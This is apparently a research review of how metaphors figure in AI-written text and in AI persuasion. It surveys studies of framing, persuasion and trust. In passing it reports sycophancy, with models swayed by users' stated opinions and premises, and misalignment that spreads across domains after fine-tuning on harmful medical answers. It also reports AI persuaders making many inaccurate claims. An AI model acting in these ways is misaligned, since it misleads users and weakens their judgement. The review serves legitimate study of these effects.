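Such a count looks feasible. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2026) reports that models with suitable extra training identify metaphors with a median score of 0.79, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. *When People are Floods* (2025) has already compared metaphors in tweets about immigration by liberal and conservative authors, using source domains such as war and commodities. But a simple count can confuse reporting a metaphor with using it. In one of the paper's examples, a liberal's tweet received a very high metaphor score for reporting that a politician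 had once compared immigration policy to pest control. The tweet's author was quite possibly criticising the comparison. Chatbots often report other people's metaphors when they describe a debate, and a simple count would treat "politicians compare the deficit to a credit card bill, but economists object" as a use of the credit card metaphor.

Nobody seems to have published a count, by political lean, of the metaphors in model-written text. It is unknown whether these metaphors favour the left, the right or neither, and the results on stance can't show which.

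### When the user brings the metaphor

The metaphor often comes from the user, who might ask, "We've maxed out the national credit card, so what should we cut first?" A model could repeat the phrase but base its answer on other grounds. It could reason as if the government were a household, and advise it to give up luxuries, protect essentials and pay down the balance. Or it could object that governments have no card limit. The second response applies conclusions about household budgets to a state, which a model can avoid doing even if it repeats "credit card".

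There is little direct evidence on how often models do each of these. The indirect evidence comes from studies of vocabulary, grammar and loaded wording. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes a rubric for whether advice works within the user's assumptions or challenges them, which researchers could adapt to metaphors.

Models pick up users' words. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied real conversations with ChatGPT and measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a noun when the message before it did. If "budget" appeared in 50 per cent of replies to messages containing it and in 6 per cent of all replies, its score would be 0.50 − 0.06 = 0.44. Across 100 frequent nouns, ChatGPT's average in English was 0.442. Users replying to ChatGPT scored 0.141, about the same as people talking to people.

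Part of that difference comes from the roles in the conversation, since a chatbot has to answer the question it was given, while the user can move on. The models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, were also old. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth, 2025) had 16 open models fill in one speaker's lines in existing dialogues. The versions with post-training generally matched the other speaker's style less than the versions without it. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) finds that instruction-tuned models share more grammar with the previous speaker than people do, but show no more reuse that depends on what that speaker had just written. Some apparent mirroring may be the models' usual way of writing.

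Maheshwary, Liu and Mao (2024), in *Investigating the Role of Metaphors in Human-AI Conversation and Engagement*, used MetaPro to identify metaphors in 543 ChatGPT conversations. Users who wrote more metaphors tended to get more back, with a correlation of 0.21, which accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in ChatGPT's metaphor use. The topic of conversation could explain this correlation without any mirroring, because both sides may use more metaphors when discussing marketing than when discussing code. The correlation is also between the numbers of metaphors each side used, so it doesn't show that ChatGPT reused the user's metaphors.

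The wording of a question can change a model's position as well as its vocabulary. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs for the seven open models and 4.2 per cent for the three closed ones. The researchers also tried questions with different premises, such as one stressing that immigrants put pressure on public services and another that they contribute to growth. On a five-point scale, the average gap between answers to the two sides' versions was 0.74 points for terms and 1.14 for premises.

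A metaphor in a question works partly like a loaded term and partly like a premise, since "maxed out" implies that the country has reached its limit. These results make it likely that metaphors also change models' answers, but the study did not test metaphors separately. The loaded terms also differed somewhat in meaning, so a model that responded to them differently was not necessarily making a mistake. *FramingQA* (2026) tested for a clearer kind of error by keeping the factual evidence the same and varying whether the question assumed a right or a wrong answer. Models gave inconsistent answers, which the paper attributes to reasoning from the false assumption.

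How firmly the user speaks also matters. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested 14 models on 42,000 questions and found that a user's opinion could sway all of them. The effect was strongest when the user presented the opinion as one shared with the model, using phrases such as "we think". Political metaphors often take this form, as in "our" credit card or the debts "we" leave our children.

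However, models can also favour their own views. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that every model it tested would argue for either side of an issue on request. When the user asked for help with a real decision, the models responded less to the user's stated preference but were just as opinionated. A model might accept a user's household metaphor and still steer the advice towards its own view, perhaps by suggesting a mortgage.

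### Beast and virus in reasoning models

*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Shu and colleagues, January 2026) presents an example similar to the experiments that called crime a beast or a virus, but with a reasoning model, a type that works through a problem before answering. With "beast", the model's output leaned towards jails and control, and with "virus", towards schools, jobs and social programmes. The two words also activated different concepts inside the model.

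This was an illustration rather than an experiment. Hu and colleagues don't report how many prompts they used, and they include no statistics and no version with plain wording, so it shows only that a model can respond this way. They also leave open whether a metaphor has to come before the facts to affect a model, as it apparently did with human readers.

Hu and colleagues measured the effect of metaphors in training data. Other researchers had found that a model trained on bad advice in one field may start to give bad advice in others. Hu and colleagues trained some models on harmful medical answers after hiding the words that a detector had marked as metaphors, and others after hiding the same number of random words. The bad behaviour spread less to questions about law and security when the metaphors were hidden. The difference was large for Qwen3-32B and small for a smaller model based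 on Llama. They conclude that metaphors help to carry what a model learns from one field to another, which is plausible because a metaphor links two fields.

The detector was weak, though. On a standard test, human annotators agreed with only about half of the words it marked as metaphors, and it missed more than half of those they found. In another experiment, extra training on poems made the bad behaviour spread further, but roughly half of that increase remained when the researchers hid the poems' metaphors. Either the detector had missed many of them or something else in the poems contributed. None of this shows how a finished model answers a user who calls crime a beast.

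A proper test would also have to account for models recognising the original study, since they have probably read about the beast and the virus and may produce the textbook result for that reason. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) examined a different classic effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or as losses. The open model gpt-oss-120B showed almost no such effect until the prompt named the effect. That finding rests on very few scenarios, but it is a good reason to test models with new metaphors on an unfamiliar issue, and to include a version without a metaphor.

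### Getting one's own metaphor back

Suppose a user thinks it 60 per cent likely that the country is close to its borrowing limit, and asks a model what to cut now that the national credit card is maxed out. The model replies with a fluent, well-organised plan for living within the nation's means. If the plan came from an independent adviser who would write it 75 per cent of the time when the limit was close and 25 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the user's odds should triple from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of about 82 per cent. But if the model would have written the plan for anyone who mentioned the card, the reply is no evidence about the limit, and the user should stay at 60 per cent. A user who can't tell these cases apart may mistake their own assumption for independent confirmation.

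Nobody seems to have tested what happens when a model goes along with a user's metaphor. In related research by Batista and Griffiths, among others, which *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites, models that agreed with users made them more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth. A model might well object when a user compares public debt to a credit card, because it can learn from the many objections economists have published. No such literature exists for a user's private metaphor, such as a marriage as a sinking ship, so the model might be more likely to accept it and advise the user on how to leave.

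A model that adopts each user's metaphor would also push people further apart, because it would give household reasoning to people who already think of a household and farm reasoning to those who think of a farm. This differs from the worry about repeated metaphors, which is that they move many people the same way. The same model could have both effects if it used the household metaphor for neutral questions and the user's metaphor for the rest. Researchers could test this by putting neutral, household and farm versions of one question to several models and recording which metaphor the reasoning in each reply is based on.

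## Whether metaphor is part of what makes AI persuasive

There is now strong evidence that AI text can persuade people, that is, change their attitudes or beliefs. The claim that metaphors contribute to this effect needs separate evidence. A chatbot's answer about public debt may compare government borrowing to a farmer's loan, but it may also contain interest rates, historical examples and replies to objections, and any of these, rather than the metaphor, could be what persuades the reader.

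### AI against human persuaders

Early comparisons between AI and people came out roughly even. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, which gave 12 estimates of the difference between AI and human persuaders. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a plausible range from −0.05 to 0.09. Both may still have changed people's minds, because this figure measures only the difference between them. The 12 estimates varied far more than chance would explain. AI seemed to do relatively better in conversations than in single messages, but this finding is tentative because the analysis fitted five predictors to only 12 estimates.

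The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Newer models have done much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points, compared with a non-political chat.

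| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the human side several advantages. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They voted on which issues to argue, did about eight hours of paid research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then received coaching, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average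 gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero (plausible range −1.7 to 1.6) when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and slowed them to about 92 seconds. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds.

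The AI in these studies had instructions to persuade, and the researchers paid people to take part, so the results probably overstate how much an ordinary answer influences a reader. They establish that AI text can persuade, and the result at human speed is a first clue about how it does so.

### Facts, volume or style

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) sorts the features that make a message persuasive into content, structure and style. A similar division gives three explanations of why AI is persuasive. It may supply relevant facts and reasons. It may produce so much text so quickly that the case looks strong or readers have no time to think of objections. Or it may write in a persuasive style, including confident wording, stories and metaphors. These explanations predict different results when researchers change one feature of the text and keep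 the others the same.

| Change to the text | If facts persuade | If volume and pace persuade | If style persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the facts, keep the length | Much less persuasive | Little change | Little change |
| Halve the length, keep the best facts | Little change | Less persuasive | Little change |
| Change the metaphors, keep the facts and length | Little change | Little change | More or less persuasive |

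All three could be partly right, and some sentences are hard to classify. If the credit card metaphor persuades a reader, for instance, the reason may be its implied claim about a borrowing limit. To measure what the metaphor adds, an experiment has to compare it with a plain sentence that makes the same claim.

Metaphors could contribute to AI's persuasiveness without explaining why it is more persuasive than people. Human debaters use metaphors too, and if metaphors helped them and the AI equally, they would raise both sides' scores without changing the gap between them.

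### Information and storytelling

The largest test of different strategies is by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in Britain talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers told the model which side to argue for and randomly gave it one of eight strategies:

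- Information: present many facts and much evidence.
- Storytelling: share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative.
- Deep canvassing: draw out the user's views before arguing.
- Norms: show that other people, especially similar people, agree.
- Moral reframing: connect the position to the user's own moral values.
- Debate: use techniques from debates in the British Parliament.
- Mega: choose freely from descriptions of all of the above.
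- Basic: simply be as persuasive as possible.

The information strategy moved people the most, by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Averaged across the experiments, information beat the basic instruction by 2.29 points, while the next-best strategy beat the basic instruction by 1.37, so information was at least 0.9 points ahead of storytelling. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction.

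This is good evidence that telling a model to supply facts makes it more persuasive than telling it to tell stories. It is weaker evidence about metaphor, because a story about a family who lost their home need not contain a metaphor, and a model that lists figures on inflation can still call inflation a fire. The researchers counted the claims in the conversations but not the metaphors.

The claim counts are consistent with the ranking of strategies. Each additional fact-checkable claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion that the experimental conditions produced.

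Claims also tended to be less accurate when the AI made more of them. A model with web search, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the 466,769 claims as more accurate than not. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the figure was only 62 per cent when it followed the information strategy, compared with 78 per cent otherwise. In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, AI made about 22 claims per conversation and 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16 per cent across all conditions.

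The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims and persuaded no better. False claims did not put people off either. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

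### Why the slower AI lost its lead

The limit on speed and length also cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of the strength of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89 per cent of the variation in persuasion.

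The limit reduced both the number of factual claims and the number of words, so their effects are hard to separate here. Multiplying words per reply by replies per conversation gives about 1,900 words for the unrestricted AI, or one claim every 52 words. The restricted AI wrote about 350 words, or one claim every 29 words. It made claims more densely but persuaded less, so the total number of claims seems to matter more than their density. When Hackenburg and colleagues considered claims and words together, claims were more strongly associated with persuasion.

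The number of claims cannot be the whole explanation, though. Coaching raised the debaters' count by about 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims and persuaded no better, so the debaters evidently persuaded people more per claim. They may have chosen better claims or worded them better, or people may have responded to something else about the debaters, and the experiment can't show which.

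Some kinds of style do not appear to explain AI's advantage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) linked AI's advantage in an experiment to emphatic words that express conviction. In the 2026 experiments, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them did not reduce its advantage. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or careful listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

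The researchers had also told the AI to persuade by providing information, because that had worked best before. The experiments therefore compare an AI that relies on facts with people, and don't test how persuasive an equally fluent AI could be with a well-chosen metaphor.

### Same facts, different delivery

Two other experiments come closer to varying style alone. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote political messages for 4,955 Americans, sometimes imitating the language and beliefs of a US political party. Overall, the imitations were no more or less persuasive than its other messages.

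*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* compared a single generic message with a message tailored to the reader and with two kinds of conversation, one in which the AI argued back and one in which it asked questions that invited people to persuade themselves. All but one version shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. A separate check found that the facts and claims were the same in every version, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026).

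That result fits the explanation that AI persuades through facts. The same explanation helps explain why conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion* persuaded 41 to 52 per cent more than a 200-word message, since a conversation lasting several turns has room for many more facts. However, neither of the two experiments on delivery varied the metaphors alone. A party's way of talking may include metaphors, but it also includes slogans, opinions and names for opponents.

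### Conspiracy beliefs and an AI without facts

The closest evidence on AI-written metaphors comes from a study of why conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Each person then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4, which argued against the theory, and rated their confidence again. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

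| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| AI may not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the ban on evidence and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. In a second experiment with 903 people and GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation, 11.8 after a single tailored message and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic.

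To see what the AI had done instead of giving evidence, the researchers had GPT-4o rate the first message of each conversation for 16 persuasive techniques. Stories and examples often appeared in the same messages as analogies and metaphors, so the researchers combined these into one score. This score was 1.83 standard deviations higher when the AI could not use evidence than in the standard conversations. The AI had turned to stories and analogies about false beliefs and to appeals to feeling, which worked much less well than facts.

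The researchers also compared conversations after allowing for the instructions the AI had received. Where the score for facts and evidence was one standard deviation higher, belief fell by 4.9 points more. The score for stories, metaphors and examples had no clear relationship with how far belief fell. Where it was one standard deviation higher, belief fell by 1.1 points less, with a plausible range from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more.

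This is decent evidence that metaphors and stories are a poor substitute for facts when someone believes a conspiracy theory, but much weaker evidence about whether a metaphor adds anything to a text that already has the facts. The AI that used the most metaphors could not use them to explain evidence, because its instructions forbade evidence. The score also mixes metaphors with anecdotes, and the researchers chose the analysis after collecting the data. Comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, and a metaphor's effect could easily be smaller.

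Conspiracy theories are also an unusual test of persuasion, because a single fact can sometimes answer them. Someone who thinks the moon landings were fake because the flag seemed to wave can learn that a horizontal rod held it out. Disagreements over public debt seldom depend on one such fact, so a metaphor can have more influence on which considerations seem relevant.

The short replies in Costello and colleagues' study kept their effect, whereas the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues restricted lost some of its effect. These results are compatible because the short replies had about half the words but still made two-thirds of the claims (17.7 per conversation, compared with 26.2), while the restricted AI made only about a third of its usual claims and also had to wait before answering. Together, the results suggest that facts matter more than length, but they don't show how much the pace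 of the replies matters.

### Did the narrative arguments last longest?

People might remember stories after they have forgotten the figures, which would give stories an advantage that immediate ratings don't measure. Sheen (2025), in *Durable attitude change using active processing*, tested this with GPT-3.5 and 632 Americans, on whether people should be free to buy and sell kidneys. The chatbot argued in favour, using one of four kinds of argument: utilitarian (appealing to the general good), deontological (appealing to moral duty), emotional or narrative. A control group wrote down its own views instead.

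All four kinds of argument shifted attitudes at first. After seven weeks, only the people who had read narrative arguments held attitudes significantly different from their original ones. The table gives the size of each shift in standard deviations, with its p-value in brackets.

| Kind of argument | After seven weeks | After eighteen weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.19 (p = 0.08) | 0.25 (p = 0.06) |
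| Deontological | 0.14 (p = 0.19) | 0.08 (p = 0.50) |
| Emotional | 0.18 (p = 0.11) | 0.07 (p = 0.54) |
| Narrative | 0.22 (p = 0.045) | 0.24 (p = 0.055) |

The results don't show that the effect of stories lasts longest. At seven weeks, the effect of the narrative arguments just reached significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and that of the utilitarian arguments just missed it, but the two shifts were almost the same size. By eighteen weeks the utilitarian shift was slightly larger. A direct test at seven weeks found no sign that change over time differed between the five groups (p = 0.77). Even if no argument had any lasting effect, four separate tests would have a nearly one in five chance of producing at least one significant result.

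By seven weeks, only about 90 people remained in each group, so the study could have missed a real advantage for narrative. It also tested stories rather than metaphors, as the larger experiments did with their storytelling strategy.

### What 62 students can show

Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, examined both the rhetoric of ChatGPT essays and changes in their readers' opinions. Each of 62 master's students in Rome answered a survey, had ChatGPT write one essay, read it and answered a second survey. Close reading of the essays, which were about robot carers and the four-day week, found few metaphors, and those were mostly conventional, such as "can help fill the gap".

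Of the 30 students who read about robot carers and answered the question, 16 said they now saw more benefits and 12 reported no change. Seven said their concerns had grown, although the essays argued in favour of robot carers. Raffini and colleagues suggest that the stronger rhetoric in these essays may have made them less convincing than the ones about the four-day week. But the two groups read about different subjects, and robot carers raise harder ethical questions, so the rhetoric may have had nothing to do with the difference.

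A sample of 30 can show what kinds of reaction occur and suggest ideas to test, but it gives only a rough idea of how common they are. Sixteen out of 30 is 53 per cent, with a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The study had no group that read nothing, so some students might have changed their answers just because they had thought about the question twice.

The design could not isolate the effect of metaphor at any sample size, because nobody read a version with different metaphors. Even if 31 students had read a metaphorical essay and 31 a literal one, the difference between the groups would have had to be about 0.7 standard deviations for the study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Experiments on human-written metaphors have usually found far smaller effects.

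### The missing trial

No published experiment seems to have randomly varied the metaphors in AI-written arguments about a contested question. The closest work is *AI-Generated Recommendations* (2025), which describes three experiments on figurative and literal language in ChatGPT's travel and leisure recommendations. Figurative language made people more inclined to visit, apparently because it gave them a more vivid picture. This suggests that the style of AI text can influence what people want to do. But a vivid picture of a place is itself a reason to go there, so the effect may not extend to arguments where the picture isn't evidence for the claim, such as comparing government debt to a credit card to argue that a government has a borrowing limit.

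The missing trial would use one set of facts in three versions. For public debt, one version would use the household metaphor, one would use the farm metaphor and one would be literal. A language model would write all three, and researchers would check that they matched in length, tone and number of claims. Half the readers of each version would learn that an AI had written it, and the other half would believe that a person had, which makes six groups. (The researchers would have to correct the false label afterwards.)

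Earlier studies have used parts of this design. *Seatbelts and raincoats, or banks and castles* measured people's attitudes to vaccines before and after they read answers to common questions. Some answers used an explanatory metaphor, like those in the title, and others gave the same information without one. Stanford University (2025) reports experiments in which everyone on one side of an issue read the same opposing message. The researchers told some readers that a person had written it and others that AI had. The trial would combine the two methods, using text that a model actually wrote.

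The literal version is the hardest to write. If the household version describes a credit card that is nearly maxed out, the literal version should include the claim that the government is close to the most it can borrow. Otherwise the two differ in content as well as wording. Readers should rate their support for more borrowing and how close to a limit they think the government is, since human-written metaphors have changed beliefs more than attitudes. Asking them to choose what to read next could also show whether the metaphor affects the questions they ask. Several topics would be better than one, because a single pair of metaphors could be unusually good or bad.

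Such a trial would have to be large. Power is the chance that a trial detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80 per cent. To compare two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a difference of 0.1, which would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation were 25, n is about 1,570.

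Testing whether the label changes the metaphor's effect takes more people. The researchers would have to compare two differences, each with its own random error, which doubles the number of people needed per group. If the metaphor moved readers by 0.1 under one label and 0.05 under the other, the trial would have to detect a difference of only 0.05, and halving the difference multiplies the number needed by a further four.

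| What the trial should detect | People per group | Total for six groups |
|---|---|---|
| A difference of 0.1 between two groups | 1,570 | 9,420 |
| A difference of 0.04 between two groups | 9,810 | 58,900 |
| A change of 0.1 in the metaphor's effect because of the label | 3,140 | 18,840 |
| A change of 0.05 in the metaphor's effect because of the label | 12,560 | 75,360 |

Asking for people's opinions before they read would reduce the number of participants needed. If the ratings before and after reading had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first would remove about half of the random variation in the second, and 1,570 people per group would become about 800. If the label made no difference, researchers could also combine the two groups that read each version, which would halve the number needed in each. Even without these reductions, the largest trial in the table would need slightly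 fewer people than the 76,977 who took part in *The Levers of Political Persuasion*.

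## Trust in the speaker and the sense of having understood

Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of public debt may trust the chatbot more, believe its claim that the government is near a borrowing limit, or feel that they now understand public debt. These effects often occur together, but each can happen alone. A patient can trust a doctor without believing a particular diagnosis. A juror can believe the story of a witness they distrust because a receipt confirms it. Many people feel they understand how astrology is supposed to work without believing it.

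The feeling of understanding is different from understanding. Researchers measure the feeling by asking readers how well they expect to do on a test, and measure understanding by giving them the test. A metaphor could raise readers' expectations without raising their scores.

### Travel advice from ChatGPT and from a person

*AI-Generated Recommendations* found in its experiments that figurative wording in ChatGPT's travel advice made people keener to visit a place. The paper also tested whether it matters who gives the advice. Participants rated how much they would like to go, from 1 to 7, but not how much they trusted the adviser, so this test provides only indirect evidence about trust.

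In the first experiment, 119 Americans imagined asking ChatGPT about a Caribbean cruise. Those who read the figurative answer averaged 5.46 and those who read the literal one averaged 4.88, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In the second experiment, with 204 participants, the overall difference was smaller and not significant, but the effect depended on how human ChatGPT seemed to participants. In the third, 259 participants read advice presented as coming from either ChatGPT or a human travel agent.

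| Adviser | Literal wording | Figurative wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, seen as relatively human (experiment 2) | 5.01 | 5.73 |
| ChatGPT, seen as a machine (experiment 2) | 4.85 | 4.75 |
| ChatGPT (experiment 3) | 4.63 | 5.14 |
| Human travel agent (experiment 3) | 4.61 | 4.37 |

Figurative wording made no reliable difference when people saw ChatGPT as a machine or when the adviser was human. The small drops in both cases could easily be chance, so they aren't good evidence that the effect reversed. *AI-Generated Recommendations* does describe reversals in earlier research on online reviews. Readers of hotel reviews responded better to literal wording when the reviewer had little expertise, and readers in another study found long reviews more useful when the wording was literal. One explanation is that people expect figurative language in some settings, such as holiday advice, and dislike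 it where they don't expect it.

It seems odd that figurative language works better for a chatbot that seems human but not for an actual human. The paper attributes this to people suspecting a travel agent of wanting a sale but not suspecting ChatGPT of wanting anything. That is plausible, but the third experiment did not measure suspicion. The second experiment asked how human ChatGPT seemed only after people had read the advice, so those who enjoyed it may have rated ChatGPT as more human for that reason.

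If the suspicion account is right, it also matters for political metaphors. A voter who hears a finance minister compare the budget to a household's may wonder what the minister wants to cut, but may not look for a motive when a chatbot makes the same comparison.

Maheshwary and colleagues counted metaphors in 543 ChatGPT conversations and found almost no relationship between how many metaphors ChatGPT used and how long the conversation lasted (a correlation of −0.056). We can learn less from this study because conversation length is a poor measure of engagement and doesn't measure trust. A user may leave because the first answer settled the question, or stay because no answer has. The researchers also suggest that long conversations contained richer metaphors, but they classed only 24 conversations as long.

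### Arguing back

In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people also argued back less and changed their minds more when they thought they were talking to an AI rather than a person. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote every reply, with instructions to argue against the participant's original view.

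In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many thought it could not really hold an opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. Tomaino concludes that people saw little point in arguing, and that defending their own view less made them more open to the opposite one. Since only the label differed, the experiments are good evidence that it changed both how much people argued and how much they were persuaded. They are weaker evidence that arguing less caused the persuasion, because something else about the label could have caused both. Tomaino's summary gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and the topic was when to exercise, which few people care deeply about.

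*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* cites three studies in which people trusted a text less when they were told or reminded that AI had written it. According to the title of one, by Böhm and colleagues, people "devalue generative AI's competence but not its advice", meaning that they thought less of the speaker but not of what they read.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because an AI label can lower trust and still increase persuasion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an argument would move a fully trusting reader by 10 points if the reader raised no objections. A reader who thinks a person wrote it gives it 90 per cent of its weight, which would move them 9 points, but they think of objections that reduce the shift by 4, to 5 points. A reader who thinks an AI wrote it gives it only 80 per cent of its weight, which would move them 8 points,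 but their objections reduce the shift by only 1, to 7 points.

The result changes if readers would raise few objections even without the label, as they might when skimming an article. If objections reduce the shift by 1 point with or without the label, the reader moves 8 points without it and 7 with it. An AI label could make the same argument less persuasive in an article but more persuasive in a conversation. Researchers could test this by presenting one text in both formats.

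Tomaino's experiments did not vary the use of metaphor in the replies. But readers limit a metaphor's influence mainly by objecting to it, as the economists who wrote to the BBC did, and a reader who doesn't bother to argue with a chatbot will not object, even silently.

### Detail, tone and polish

People can also show trust by acting on what an AI tells them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 320 people judged whether a student had passed a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

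People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral, one-paragraph explanation than when it gave none, but their judgements were no more accurate. They became less discerning, and much of the extra reliance came in cases where the AI was wrong. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated language, did not increase reliance further.

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, studied belief more directly. Each of 304 participants rated their belief in 24 statements, half of them factual and half opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after reading an AI response. Some responses gave one fact and one source, and others gave several facts, sources and statistics. The tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly").

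Beliefs moved towards the AI's position by an average of 10.6 points after hedged responses, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. The researchers estimate that more detail added about 3.7 points. Compared with hedging, a neutral tone made people more likely to switch sides, but an emphatic tone did not. The model's default tone was neutral, and it hedged only when the researchers asked for it. In the factual half, the AI was always right, so people who moved towards it were improving their judgement. The experiment can't show how much a false answer in the same tone would have moved them.

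Like the neutral responses, a metaphor such as "the nation's card is maxed out" makes its claim without hedging or emphasis. It may therefore be similarly persuasive, but this is a guess, since Wu and colleagues did not vary the use of metaphor.

Credibility can rise without any change in the evidence. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts along chains of 100 AI agents, all running Gemini 3.0 Flash, and told each agent to share the important parts with the next. They started with ten versions of a passage about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absolutely certain. The originals ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of assertiveness. By the end of the chains, all were close to 4.4.

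People then read either the originals or the relayed versions. The average credibility rating, out of 7, rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for a hedged text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for an assertive one. Readers also thought the relayed versions expressed a more appropriate level of confidence, but they were no more inclined to use sweeteners. The originals were deliberately overcautious or overconfident, and a human editor who moderated them might have raised the ratings just as much.

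Relaying also removed information. In a separate test with a news article about library renovations, readers of the original answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the relayed version. Readers of the relayed version did notice that it was less informative. Hedges were among the first details lost, often within a single relay. Ghafouri and Ferrara did not study metaphors either, but a model that summarises an explanation might similarly keep a memorable comparison and drop the sentence about where the comparison fails.

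Advice can make people more confident whether it is good or bad. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge 40 claims and let them ask for advice in one of eight styles. The researchers wrote most of the advice by hand. People became more confident after every style, even a series of probing questions that did not improve their accuracy. The style they liked best surrounded the evidence with distracting context and produced no significant gain in accuracy. A plain statement of the evidence produced one of the largest gains but ranked in the middle for popularity. Each style appeared with only five claims, so the comparison between styles is rough.

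### Analogies that make a subject feel familiar

Teaching offers the best evidence on understanding, because researchers can test students after they read an analogy. In *Reading analogies can lead to illusions of understanding in Geoscience*, Wiley, Griffin and colleagues gave undergraduates textbook extracts of about 1,000 words on six topics, including glaciers and earthquakes. The students predicted how many of five questions they would get right on each topic, then answered them. Simple analogies raised the students' predictions but not their scores. Elaborating the analogies with images improved both their scores and their judgement of how well they had understood.

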